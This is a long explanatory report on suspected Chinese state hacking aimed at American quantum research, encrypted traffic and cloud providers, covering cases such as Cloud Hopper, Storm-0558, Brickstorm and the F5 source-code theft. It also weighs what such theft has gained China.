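There seems to be no public case of Chinese state hackers stealing quantum technology from a named American company, university or laboratory, though US officials have warned of such thefts for years. The officials have restricted exports to about 30 Chinese quantum organizations, mainly for buying American equipment rather than for hacking. They also often warn that spies are copying encrypted data now to read it years later.

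### What a thief could copy

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and it should solve a few kinds of problems far faster than any ordinary computer. Quantum communication sends information in single particles of light, which an eavesdropper can't read without disturbing them. Quantum sensors use the sensitivity of atoms and other tiny systems to measure things like magnetic fields, gravity and time. In June 2026 the US Army said it had demonstrated a quantum sensor that could help soldiers detect radio signals and locate their source, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House expected to direct intelligence agencies to protect quantum research* (2026).

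A hacker could copy device designs, control software and unpublished results from a quantum laboratory. The designs show how the qubits are arranged and connected, the software times the laser or microwave pulses that operate them, and the unpublished results show which materials and designs failed.

Error-correction methods may be the most valuable quantum secrets to steal for their size. Even a good qubit has an error roughly once in a thousand operations, so engineers spread each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. In 2024, IBM researchers described a method that protects 12 logical qubits with 288 physical ones. The standard method would need nearly 3,000. A rival who stole the new method early could have planned a much smaller machine, but the advantage would have lasted only until IBM published the method in a scientific journal, as quantum researchers often do.

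Other parts of the work are much harder to copy. A laboratory has to make nearly perfect qubits, keep many of them tuned at once and, for some designs, cool them almost to absolute zero. These tasks take the kind of unwritten skill that Gilli and Gilli think hackers can't steal.

China may still be better placed to use stolen quantum designs than stolen chip layouts. In November 2026, the Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy, which two senators co-chair, listed research, software and private investment as American strengths but warned that China's manufacturing could erode the U.S. lead, according to *The US wants its quantum lead to turn into factories* (Johnson, 2026). China's manufacturing will matter more once there is a useful quantum computer to build. For now, laboratory skill is probably a bigger obstacle than manufacturing.

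### What officials have warned about

In 2021, US counterintelligence officials put quantum technology on their short list of fields to protect. In April 2024, the FBI announced a team to protect quantum research from foreign governments (Baker, *FBI Warns of Foreign Adversary Threat to Quantum Technology*, 2024). Paul Abbate, the bureau's deputy director, said the team would work to stop foreign governments from stealing innovations, according to *Safeguarding Quantum Science and Technology*, an article on a trade website. The article itself, not Abbate, adds that China wants to "fast-track" its access to the technology by illegal means.

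The FBI's Chicago office also met quantum researchers and companies that year at Fermilab, a national laboratory in Illinois. Chicago Quantum Exchange's *FBI Chicago, Bloch Quantum Tech Hub partner to secure region’s quantum assets* begins with three examples of theft, all by employees rather than hackers. One is the Google case against Linwei Ding. In the others, a General Electric engineer hid turbine secrets in a photograph of a sunset, and an engineer in California took technology for filtering smartphone signals. The organizers acknowledged that none of the thefts involved quantum technology.

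Current and former officials often describe recruitment as the main danger. In August 2025 the US government warned researchers that China was increasingly trying to recruit American experts in quantum technology and other fields, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Michael McLaughlin, a former counterintelligence chief in the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, told Nextgov/FCW that quantum research is a "soft target" because it is valuable and its community is small and open. He said a foreign government could recruit a researcher, win over a supplier or buy a laboratory through a private equity fund.

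If he is right, hacking cases might be rare because a spy who hires the scientist gets the unwritten skill as well as the files. But more than half of the American quantum workforce was born abroad, according to the FBI, so treating foreign researchers as suspects could leave the United States without many of the people it needs.

In a June 2026 order on quantum technology, President Trump told the FBI to propose how many staff it would need to expand its quantum protection team, whose work covers "cybersecurity threats" (Federal Register, 2026). He also wanted the team to share more information about threats with companies and universities. The order doesn't describe an attack that prompted this.

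### Why the US lists Chinese quantum organizations

The Commerce Department's Entity List is a better record than the warnings, because it names organizations and gives the reasons for listing them. American companies need a license to sell to anyone on it.

In November 2021 the department added the company QuantumCTek and a national laboratory in Hefei, among others. Officials feared these organizations could use American technology to break encryption, produce "unbreakable" encryption, or develop ways to detect stealth aircraft and submarines, according to Engadget's *US blocks companies aiding Chinese military's quantum computing efforts*.

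The largest group of quantum listings came in May 2024, when the department added 22 institutions, including four branches of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In its Federal Register notice (2024), the department accuses the organizations it names of "acquiring and attempting to acquire U.S.-origin items" to advance China's quantum technology. One was a Nanjing maker of cryogenic equipment, which is consistent with China needing cooling hardware as well as designs.

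By Kharon's count, the Commerce Department added seven more Chinese firms for quantum work in March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* says the aim is to restrict China's ability to acquire and develop quantum technologies for military use.

These accusations concern purchases, and Commerce does cite hacking when it thinks it has grounds to. In the same month as the first quantum listings, it listed the Israeli spyware company NSO Group for supplying hacking tools to foreign governments. The quantum listings show that the US government takes China's quantum research seriously, but they are not evidence that any of these organizations received files stolen by hackers.

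### Is there a named victim?

*Quantum Tech and Espionage* collects public cases from around the world, the newest from 2025, and reports that no quantum company "has been named publicly as compromised". It was written by the founder of the advisory firm Applied Quantum, who used to work in counterespionage. He believes that spies are targeting the whole field, so he would have had good reason to include a Chinese break-in at a quantum company if he had known of one. He also describes a stranger who followed him around Vienna and then questioned him about quantum sensors.

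His Chinese cases mostly involve people, including Chinese scientists who trained in Western quantum laboratories and returned home to work on military projects. He acknowledges that this involved no "outright hacking or theft". He also cites Charles Lieber, a Harvard nanoscientist convicted of lying about his paid work for a Chinese university, but that case did not involve stolen quantum research.

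The essay also presents the US sanctions on affiliates of a Chinese company called Corad as a case of quantum smuggling, but Engadget reported that it wasn't clear that quantum computing was involved. The only hacking incidents for which the essay names American quantum organizations are attempts it links to Russia, and it says most of the details are classified.

The closest documented Chinese case is QTFY's intrusion at three Energy Department laboratories in September 2024. The department's laboratories lead five national quantum research centers, so a hacker inside one of the laboratories might be able to reach quantum research. That possibility is a reason to ask what QTFY was looking for, but it isn't evidence that QTFY took any quantum research.

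As with AI companies, there may well be cases that the victims or the FBI have kept quiet. Google, IBM and Microsoft all build quantum computers, so hackers could also take quantum files during a break-in known for something else. At an event in January 2026, counterintelligence officials said that foreign governments and criminals were already showing interest in quantum research, hardware and talent, according to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Federal Agencies Are Stepping Up for the Quantum Security Transition* (2026). The officials may have been referring to secret cases, but outsiders can't check.

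### Collecting encrypted data to read later

Speakers at the January event distinguished between protecting quantum research from theft and protecting other data from quantum computers. A spy who copies encrypted data to read later threatens that data without needing to steal any quantum technology.

When two computers set up a secure connection, they usually agree on a secret key using a method that relies on a very hard mathematical problem. The widely used RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers multiply to give a very large number. A large enough quantum computer could solve that problem quickly. Someone who had recorded the whole connection, including the exchange that set up the key, could then work out the key and read the rest.

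This is called "harvest now, decrypt later". It is state hacking if a spy breaks into a router to copy the traffic, but a government can get the same data without hacking by tapping a cable on its own territory.

The defense is post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that experts think even a quantum computer can't solve quickly. Switching to it protects only what an organization sends afterward, not data that somebody has already copied.

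### How long does a secret have to last?

Suppose a US agency sends three pieces of information in 2026, all with the older encryption. The table compares two dates on which that encryption might fail. One is in the 2030s, when many experts expect a quantum computer to break it, according to Nextgov/FCW. The other is 2029, in case of an unexpected breakthrough.

| Information sent in 2026 | Must stay secret until | If encryption fails in 2035 | If it fails in 2029 |
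|---|---|---|---|
| A position in trade talks | 2028 | Safe | Safe |
| A chip design | 2031 | Safe | Readable 2 years too early |
| The name of an informant | 2046 | Readable 11 years too early | Readable 17 years too early |

The agency also keeps sending vulnerable messages until it switches. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed adding the years a secret must last to the years the switch will take. If the total is more than the number of years until the encryption fails, some secrets will come out too early. The informant's name must stay secret for 20 years. If the agency switches in 2030, four years from now, and the encryption fails in 2035, the total is 24 years, compared with nine until the failure. A name sent just before the switch would become readable 15 years too early.

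The US government's deadlines partly reflect this. In June 2026, Trump gave agencies until 2035 to finish the switch, but their most important systems must change how they set up keys by 2030 and how they make digital signatures by 2031, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Signatures can wait a little longer because a spy can forge them only after the method fails and gains nothing by collecting them in advance.

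### What the December 2026 statement changes

On 2 December the NSA and two other US offices said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The three offices judged that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the affected methods or explain the discoveries.

In a separate announcement the same day, the NSA (2026) used the more alarming phrase "significant threat" to describe the AI discoveries together with the older worry about quantum computers, though news reports tended to apply it to the AI discoveries alone. The agency told the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their switch. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026) that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and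 Oracle supported a faster switch.

In its detailed guidance, the NSA tells operators of those systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies widely use, but it does not say that anyone has broken them, according to Matishak and Martin. The agency also accepts larger RSA keys as a stopgap, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed somebody could already break RSA at that size. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

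Anthropic had published research a few days earlier on a possible attack against lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the new post-quantum methods. The company said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice. Matishak and Martin wrote that it was not clear whether the NSA's warning referred to this research. They noted that the NSA spoke of more than one company and left the lattice-based standards in its guidance unchanged.

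The December statement matters to the timing argument because an AI might find an attack that works on ordinary computers. Spies would then not have to wait for a quantum computer, and the failure date could be closer to 2029 than to 2035. Outsiders cannot say how much earlier it might be without knowing which methods are affected and how badly. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) complains that the experts who could explain are staying quiet. He also notes a Reuters report that the NSA has already made AI companies stop their research on cryptography. If the report is correct, the agency is probably more worried than the joint statement suggests.

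### Does China store data for this purpose?

The NSA wrote in its December announcement that "adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available." This is a stronger claim than the usual warning that an adversary could do this. The NSA is in a good position to know, but it named no country, gave no evidence, and was also trying to persuade people to replace their equipment.

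China is probably storing encrypted messages to decrypt later with a quantum computer. Intelligence agencies have long kept messages they couldn't read. American codebreakers began working on Soviet telegrams in 1943 and were still decoding some of them in 1980. NSA rules that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 let the agency keep encrypted messages for as long as they might be useful to its codebreakers. The Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon could have copied encrypted traffic when it broke into several American telephone companies, but the published accounts of that campaign are mainly about call records and conversations the hackers could use immediately.

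Evidence would be hard to find even if China were storing a lot of encrypted data. Senders can't notice their traffic being copied from a cable, and the stored data would be on computers in China. Investigators who catch a hacker copying encrypted files also can't easily tell whether the hacker plans to wait for a quantum computer or hopes to steal the password soon.

Most of the hackers described so far didn't need to wait to decrypt what they stole. UNC6508 copied emails it could read at once, and Chimera logged in with real passwords and took ordinary files. Storing encrypted data makes most sense against targets that hackers can't get into, such as well-protected military and diplomatic networks, and the owners of those networks are unlikely to tell the public what was stolen.

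## Why is cloud computing both a target and a way in?

Hackers mostly break into cloud companies to get at their customers. One provider may hold the email, files and programs of thousands of organizations, and whoever controls the right account or key can get into many customers' data without attacking each organization separately. In most of the documented Chinese cases, the hackers took customers' data rather than the technology that runs the cloud. Some also took source code, probably to look for flaws to use in later break-ins.

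### How providers keep their customers apart

A company that rents computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft usually shares physical machines with other customers. Software called a hypervisor divides each machine into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers and normally can't read each other's memory. Escaping from one virtual machine into another is possible but difficult, and none of the intrusions described below depended on it.

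Customers also share services such as email. Microsoft gives each business customer a tenant, a separate area with its own users, files and settings. No physical barrier separates tenants. Tenants stay apart mainly because the provider's identity system checks who is asking for what.

When an employee wants to read her mail, she first proves who she is to the identity system, usually with a password and a one-time code. The identity system creates a token, a short piece of data that names her and lists what she may open, signs it with a secret key, and sends it to her browser. Her browser sends the token to the mail server, which checks the signature with a matching public key that can confirm signatures but can't make them. If the signature is valid, the server opens her mailbox.

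The mail server normally doesn't contact the identity system to confirm that it issued that token. This is fast, and it lets one login work for dozens of services. But a thief who has the secret signing key can forge a token for any user the key covers, and the server can't distinguish it from a real one. Changing passwords doesn't help, because the thief never uses a password. Providers therefore try to keep signing keys in special hardware that they can't be copied from, and to replace the keys often.

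Other kinds of access also reach beyond one customer. Many organizations pay an outside company to run their computers, and that company's administrators can log in to all its customers' systems. Programs also have accounts, and a backup service, for example, may have permission to read every mailbox in a tenant. The service proves its identity with a secret, and its maker may keep the secrets for all its customers in one place.

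| What the intruder controls | Who normally uses it | What it can open |
|---|---|---|
| One employee's password or token | The employee | Whatever that employee can open |
| A customer's administrator account | The customer's IT staff | Most of that customer's data |
| A service company's administrator account | The service company's staff | The networks of every client the account serves |
| A program's secret | A supplier's software | The data that customers let the program read |
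| Management software for virtual machines | The IT staff who run a private cloud | Every virtual machine in that cloud |
| The provider's signing key | The identity system | Every account that accepts the key |

Services also trust each other's tokens, so a small break-in can quickly become a large one. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who started on a software developer's own computer and gained full administrator access to a company's cloud in under 72 hours. They abused the trust between a service that builds software automatically and the cloud platform. That attack has no known link to China, but a state group could use the same route. It could also buy access from criminals. CrowdStrike found criminals advertising access to 277 technology companies in the year to March 2026, an increase of nearly 30 percent.

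### Cloud Hopper and the service companies

By 2014, a group called APT10 had begun breaking into managed service providers, companies that run other organizations' computers remotely. The campaign got its name from *Operation Cloud Hopper*, a report that the accounting firm PwC UK and the defense company BAE Systems published in April 2017. The name is a little misleading, because the group mainly attacked IT outsourcing companies, only some of which sold cloud hosting.

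Prosecutors described the method in the US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, which announced an indictment in December 2018. The hackers first installed malware disguised as ordinary operating-system files on a service company's computers and used it to steal administrators' passwords. Those passwords also worked on the clients' networks, so the hackers could move from one client to the next much as a real administrator would. They packed the data they wanted into encrypted archives, which they copied to the service company or another of its clients before sending them to their own computers.

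This detour made the theft harder to notice. A client expects to exchange a lot of data with the company that runs its computers, so its defenses are unlikely to stop a large transfer to that company. The hackers often kept the archives in the Recycle Bin until they were ready to move them, according to PwC UK. They also put malware on unimportant machines that administrators seldom look at, so they would still have a way in if somebody removed it from the important ones.

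PwC UK thought that access to one service company could lead to "potentially thousands" of further victims. Prosecutors alleged break-ins at companies in at least 12 countries and listed 14 victims by industry, including a global financial institution, a mining company and a driller. That list is incomplete, but nobody has shown that the hackers reached thousands of victims. Reuters reported in December 2018 that Hewlett Packard Enterprise and IBM were among the service companies.

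The hackers allegedly took the clients' intellectual property and confidential business data. Prosecutors did not identify any theft of the service companies' own cloud software or other technology. APT10 seems to have targeted the service companies mostly for their passwords.

The same indictment covers an older campaign in which APT10 allegedly broke into more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies, starting in about 2006, and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. Prosecutors listed the victims who lost information separately from more than 25 others whose computers the hackers only entered. Processor technology, one of the targeted fields, is on the second list, so this case doesn't establish a theft of American chip designs either.

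PwC UK judged it "highly likely" that APT10 was based in China, based on the group's choice of targets and on when its members built malware, registered domains and broke into networks, which fitted a Chinese working day. Prosecutors went much further and named two men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, who worked for a company in Tianjin and allegedly acted in association with the MSS's bureau there. Britain, Australia and New Zealand also publicly said that APT10 acted for the Chinese government, and China denied it, according to CCDCOE's *Operation Cloudhopper (2017)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-backed research center in Estonia. The charges are still allegations, but four governments endorsed the attribution, and few of the other cases have that much support.

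### Storm-0558 and the Microsoft signing key

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used one of Microsoft's own signing keys to get much wider access without going through a service company. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major hacking incidents.

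Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. It had meant to retire the key in March 2021. Its identity system for businesses replaced old keys automatically, but the consumer system still relied on people to do it. In 2021 Microsoft linked a major cloud outage to one of these manual replacements and stopped doing them. It had no alert for old keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

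A consumer key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But at customers' request, Microsoft had built a single place where their programs could look up the valid keys for both consumer and business accounts. It did not properly update the code that programs used to check tokens, so some programs, including business email, no longer distinguished between the two kinds of key. Microsoft thinks the hackers may have discovered this by trial and error.

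The hackers ran a program that created a token in the name of the person whose mail they wanted and signed it with the stolen key. Because of the flaw, Outlook's web version accepted the token and opened the mailbox, and the hackers downloaded the messages. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that they could have done this to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

The hackers broke into email accounts at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Representative Don Bacon. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing. Raimondo's department writes the export rules for AI chips, so her emails may have been more useful to Chinese chip buyers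 than most engineers' files.

The hackers used strikingly little of their access. Microsoft thinks they were selective because every extra mailbox increased the risk of detection. The board thought they also gave priority to information that was valuable and would soon be out of date.

### How the State Department noticed

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid for a premium license that included logs of every mailbox access, and its analysts had written an alert for unusual access, which they called "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert went off in mid-June 2023. It had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

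The Commerce Department had no such license and learned of the breach only when Microsoft called a week later. Microsoft first said the hackers had taken data on 21 June, but later records showed they had been in since at least 6 June. Commerce couldn't check this because Microsoft had not collected detailed logs for customers who didn't pay for them.

Microsoft disabled the key in late June. The hackers almost immediately began sending deceptive emails to try to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that they had lost access. Disabling the key also made the hackers easier to track. Microsoft's own systems no longer used the key, so any token signed with it had to come from the hackers.

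### The missing explanation

Microsoft still did not know how the hackers got the key when the board finished its review, nine months after the discovery. The company had tested 46 theories, including that an insider had stolen the key when Microsoft created it and that the hackers had a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption.

In September 2023 Microsoft said the key had most probably leaked into a crash dump, a file that records what a computer was doing when it failed. Microsoft had no evidence that any crash dump contained the key. It soon realized its statement was wrong and told the board so in November, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

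Microsoft's best lead on how the key was stolen is an earlier break-in, though it has no direct evidence that the two are linked. In 2020 it bought Affirmed Networks, which made software for mobile networks. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already taken over an Affirmed engineer's computer by then. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a login for its own network. Between April and August 2021, the hackers copied a token from that computer and used it to pose as the engineer. They searched Microsoft's internal documents for information on how it manages Azure, its cloud platform, and how it handles identities.

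In this case the hackers did take something that belonged to the cloud provider itself. The key was only a secret number, though, and wouldn't help anybody build a rival to Azure. The documents from 2021 might help a little, but the hackers' choice of subjects suggests that they wanted to break into Azure rather than copy it.

That also fits the group's history. Google linked at least one "entity" tied to Storm-0558 to the hackers behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. The Aurora hackers wanted to know where companies kept the source code of their login systems, which engineers wrote it and how the companies stored their keys. According to the board, the hackers are known to have stolen source code.

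### Was the breach preventable?

The board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It blamed a series of avoidable errors, said that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul and noted that other cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked.

The finding is persuasive about the stolen mail. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, it would have been useless by 2023. If business email had rejected consumer keys, the government mailboxes would have been safe from this attack, although the personal accounts would not. The finding is less persuasive about the theft of the key, because nobody knows how it happened, and a hacker skilled enough to steal the 2016 key might have stolen a newer one.

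Microsoft has "high confidence" that Storm-0558 is a distinct group and describes it as based in China. The board wrote that several sources thought the group had ties to the Chinese government, and the FBI considered the campaign consistent with the work of a state. None of them publicly named an agency or contractor. Beijing called the accusation disinformation.

### Silk Typhoon and Murky Panda

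Hackers can also steal the credentials that a supplier's software uses to get into customers' systems. In December 2024 the US Treasury Department told Congress that intruders had obtained a key from BeyondTrust, whose online service the department used for technical support. The key let them get past the service's security, control some employees' computers remotely and read unclassified documents. The Record's *US charges Chinese nationals in cyberattacks on Treasury, dissidents and more* connects the breach to the March 2025 charges against Yin Kecheng, Zhou Shuai and others. The Justice Department also calls Yin and Zhou's group Silk Typhoon.

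Microsoft reported the same month that Silk Typhoon had been doing this more widely since late 2024. The group stole keys and passwords from companies that sell cloud applications, data management and tools for controlling administrators' access. It used them to enter the systems of those companies' customers, especially state and local governments and IT firms. It looked for documents on US government policy and police investigations, so it was after the customers' data rather than the suppliers' products.

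In August 2025 CrowdStrike described two similar cases and blamed them on Murky Panda, which may be the same group. In one, the hackers broke into a software company that used Microsoft's identity system to reach its customers' data. They found the secret that the company's program used to identify itself, logged in to the customers' tenants as that program, and read email.

In the other case, Murky Panda broke into a company that resold Microsoft's cloud services. Customers often let such resellers administer their cloud systems, and the hackers took over an account with full administrator rights at every customer the reseller served. At one customer, they created a new user and used it to add their own login secrets to existing programs. Resetting employees' passwords would not have removed those secrets. Again the hackers read email, and CrowdStrike did not report any theft of cloud technology.

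Few security teams look for intrusions through a trusted backup program or reseller. A customer's staff will probably question a strange employee login from abroad, but they may never check what the program or reseller does. CrowdStrike has since reported a password-spraying campaign by Murky Panda, so the group evidently uses much cruder methods too.

### Brickstorm and the software beneath the cloud

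Many organizations run a private cloud in their own data centers, often with software from VMware. A VMware program called vCenter manages all the virtual machines and can start, stop or copy any of them. Hackers who control vCenter can therefore do the same without breaking into each machine.

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes how hackers used a program called Brickstorm to do this. Google's incident responders had been finding it since March 2025, mostly at American law firms, technology companies, companies that sell software as an online service, and outsourcing firms. The hackers went unnoticed for 393 days on average.

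They lasted that long mainly because they put the malware on network equipment and VMware's management systems, which often can't run security software. Many companies don't have a complete list of such devices. The hackers also used different malware samples and internet addresses for each victim, so a company couldn't find Brickstorm by searching for traces found on another victim's network. At one victim, they installed a new copy after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent for months.

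In at least two cases, the hackers used vCenter to copy important virtual machines, including the domain controllers that store employees' passwords. They opened the copied disks as files and took the passwords without ever switching the copies on, so the security software installed on them never ran. In one log that Yoder and colleagues published, the hackers made a copy, used it and deleted it within 28 minutes.

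The average of 393 days is probably too low, because it covers only discovered intrusions. After so long, many victims had already deleted their logs from the break-in, so investigators often couldn't work out how the hackers had got in.

In these intrusions the hackers stole technology, unlike in those by Silk Typhoon and Murky Panda. In several cases they logged in to a company's internal code store and downloaded whole collections of source code. Google did not name the companies or say what the code was for. Some of the victims sold online software, so the hackers may well have taken code that runs cloud services. They also read the email of developers, system administrators and people who worked on matters of interest to the Chinese government.

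The source code was probably useful mainly for further hacking. Larsen, who co-wrote the report, writes in his post *BRICKSTORM* that the group likely attacked technology companies to prepare for future operations, including by developing new exploits. He thinks it attacked law firms for information on US national security and international trade. A company that sells online software also has access to its customers, so the hackers could have used the same break-in to steal source code and to reach those customers.

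Google attributes the intrusions to UNC5221 and closely related groups, all of which it suspects are linked to China. Other companies often treat UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon as the same group, but Google does not. The hackers copied virtual machines mostly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Beijing time, which on its own is weak evidence of a link to China.

In December 2025 CrowdStrike reported that a group it calls Warp Panda had used Brickstorm in the VMware systems of American legal, technology and manufacturing companies. The group had got into one victim's network in late 2023. It also moved from private clouds into Microsoft's public cloud by reusing the login tokens of people who were already signed in. At one victim it registered its own device for the second login step, and at another it read files belonging to the network and incident response teams.

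US and Canadian government agencies published a warning about Brickstorm the same day and blamed hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. At one organization, the hackers had access from April 2024 until at least September 2025. They copied the cryptographic keys from the server that handles the organization's logins to outside services. Such keys may let a thief forge tokens for the organization's users, much as Storm-0558 did for Microsoft's customers.

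### The theft of source code from F5

The clearest theft of technology from a named American company in this field was at F5. Its BIG-IP products sit in front of websites and online applications, spreading incoming requests across many servers and blocking attacks. Large companies, governments and cloud services use them.

F5 announced in October 2025 that it had discovered the break-in that August. The hackers had long-term access to F5's development system for the product and downloaded some of the BIG-IP source code, along with information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed or disclosed. They also took details of how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. F5 found no sign that the hackers had altered its software. Doing so could have given them a way into every customer that installed an update.

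F5 blamed a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" but did not name the country, and neither did CISA when it ordered federal agencies to install F5's patches. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the investigation, reported that China was responsible, which China denied. Bloomberg also reported that F5 had sent customers a guide to finding Brickstorm.

The Brickstorm connection makes the report more believable, because only a few groups are known to use that malware and investigators link all of them to China. But F5 has not published the evidence, so readers can't check the connection. Although the theft is well documented, China's involvement is only likely.

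The theft was serious even if no Chinese company ever copies BIG-IP. Source code makes it much easier to find new flaws, and the hackers would have learned of others from the notes on unfixed flaws without having to search. The stolen customer settings could have helped them choose whom to attack first.

### SharePoint in 2025

These hackers also attack organizations that keep files on their own servers instead of in the cloud. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, and broke into hundreds of servers that customers ran themselves. The flaws did not affect the version of SharePoint in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft blamed three groups it described as based in China: Linen Typhoon, Violet Typhoon and Storm-2603. Storm-2603 also installed ransomware, so its motive may have been money.

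The attackers often stole the keys that a SharePoint server uses to sign its own data. With those keys, they could return even after the owner installed Microsoft's patch, unless the owner also replaced the keys. They could read documents on the servers they controlled, but nobody has reported that they stole SharePoint's source code.

In response to Storm-0558 in 2023, Microsoft disabled one key and protected all its cloud customers at once, whereas in 2025 every owner of a SharePoint server had to patch it. But in 2023 a single mistake had also exposed all those cloud customers, and most had no way of noticing. The Cyber Safety Review Board pointed out that cloud providers don't always announce flaws they have fixed themselves, so customers find it hard to judge how risky a provider is.

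### Stolen computing power

Hackers may also want a cloud for its computers. On 8 September 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on how attackers were using AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), UNC6508, the group that had earlier secretly copied a medical research institution's email, is behind "suspected activity" in which hackers installed open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, inside clouds they had broken into. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off* reports the same finding without the word "suspected", which overstates its certainty.

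Running a model inside the victim's cloud gives the hackers free computing power. It also gives them privacy, because no AI company can read their requests or close their accounts. Ticong (2026) explains in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that the victim's own security staff have to notice the model. The hackers could presumably also have the model sort stolen files there and send out only the useful ones, though no public account describes UNC6508 doing this.

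Privacy is probably the bigger attraction. At $3 an hour per chip, an eight-chip server big enough for a very large model costs about $17,000 a month to rent, which an intelligence service can easily afford. But renting it would leave a customer record and a payment, like the $85.70 payment that helped the FBI trace QTFY.

Stolen computing power is much less useful for getting around the chip export controls. Even DeepSeek's cheap final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would be about 40 years on one hijacked eight-chip server. A hacker who took over thousands of chips to finish sooner would add several million dollars to the customer's bill, and even a careless customer would question that.

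Criminals steal computing power too, so an unexplained AI model in a company's cloud doesn't point to China. In April an intruder used an access token left exposed on GitHub to start powerful graphics chips at a victim's expense. The intruder also switched on the victim's AI services and asked for a higher limit on graphics hardware, SecurityBrief US reported. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the cost of such attacks at hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud bills.

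Extortionists have gone further and stolen the models themselves. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's incident responders worked on several cases in which attackers took private AI models, source code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies, according to SiliconANGLE. One healthcare company lost both a model and drug research to a group that threatened to publish them. None of the victims is known to be a frontier AI developer.

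The universities and medical researchers that UNC6508 is known to prefer as victims would struggle to notice a stolen server, because they already run large calculations at odd hours and their bills vary from month to month. Ticong recommends that they match every burst of heavy computing to an approved project and a named person, and treat any burst they can't match as a possible break-in.

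## Has the hacking helped China, and have US responses reduced it?

Stolen technology has probably helped some Chinese companies, but nobody has measured how much. In AI, chips and quantum technology, nobody seems to have publicly traced a Chinese product to a state intrusion. Chinese hacking of foreign companies fell sharply between 2014 and 2016, perhaps partly because of US pressure. It later rose again, and recent US measures have had little visible effect.

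### From an intrusion to a product

To show that stolen files helped a company, an investigator has to know what the hackers took and then find it in something the company makes. Often the investigator can't find out what was taken. Chimera encrypted the files it copied in Taiwan, and NXP has never said which designs it lost.

The second step works only if the product carries traces of the original, as software sometimes does. When the American network company Cisco sued Huawei in 2003, it said that Huawei's routers repeated bugs in Cisco's code, and Huawei conceded that the routers contained some of that code. But a stolen test result that lets an engineer skip an experiment leaves no trace in the finished chip.

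*Huawei convicted of money laundering, conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and fraud* (Morales, 2026) reports that a US jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts in November 2026, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets. The verdict doesn't establish the FBI's claim that Huawei built its success on deception and theft, because a jury can find that a company conspired to steal without deciding how much of its later growth came from the theft. The case also wasn't about state hacking.

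The best-known attempt to link Chinese state hacking to a product concerns a jet engine. In 2019 CrowdStrike reported that hackers working for the Jiangsu bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) had broken into foreign suppliers of the C919, China's new airliner, between 2010 and 2015. A Chinese manufacturer was developing an engine to replace the imported one, and CrowdStrike thought the stolen data had very likely saved the manufacturer several years. CrowdStrike also said it couldn't judge how much of the engine was copied without seeing the technical specifications. The C919 entered service in 2023 with the imported engine.

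### What East Germany gained

The best measurement of what a country gains from industrial espionage comes from East Germany. Its secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that informants in the West supplied. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this database to estimate that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying.

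According to Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 draft, the database lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. Stasi staff had tagged each item with keywords, such as "Microelectronics" or "IBM", and the two economists used the most common keywords to assign items to 16 industries. For each industry in both Germanies, they calculated total factor productivity from 1970 to 1989, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. They then tested whether East German industries caught up faster after receiving more stolen information, allowing for how far behind each industry had started and for its own research, measured by patent applications.

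The industries that received more information caught up faster. A sizable increase in that flow (one standard deviation) narrowed an industry's gap with the West by about seven percentage points.

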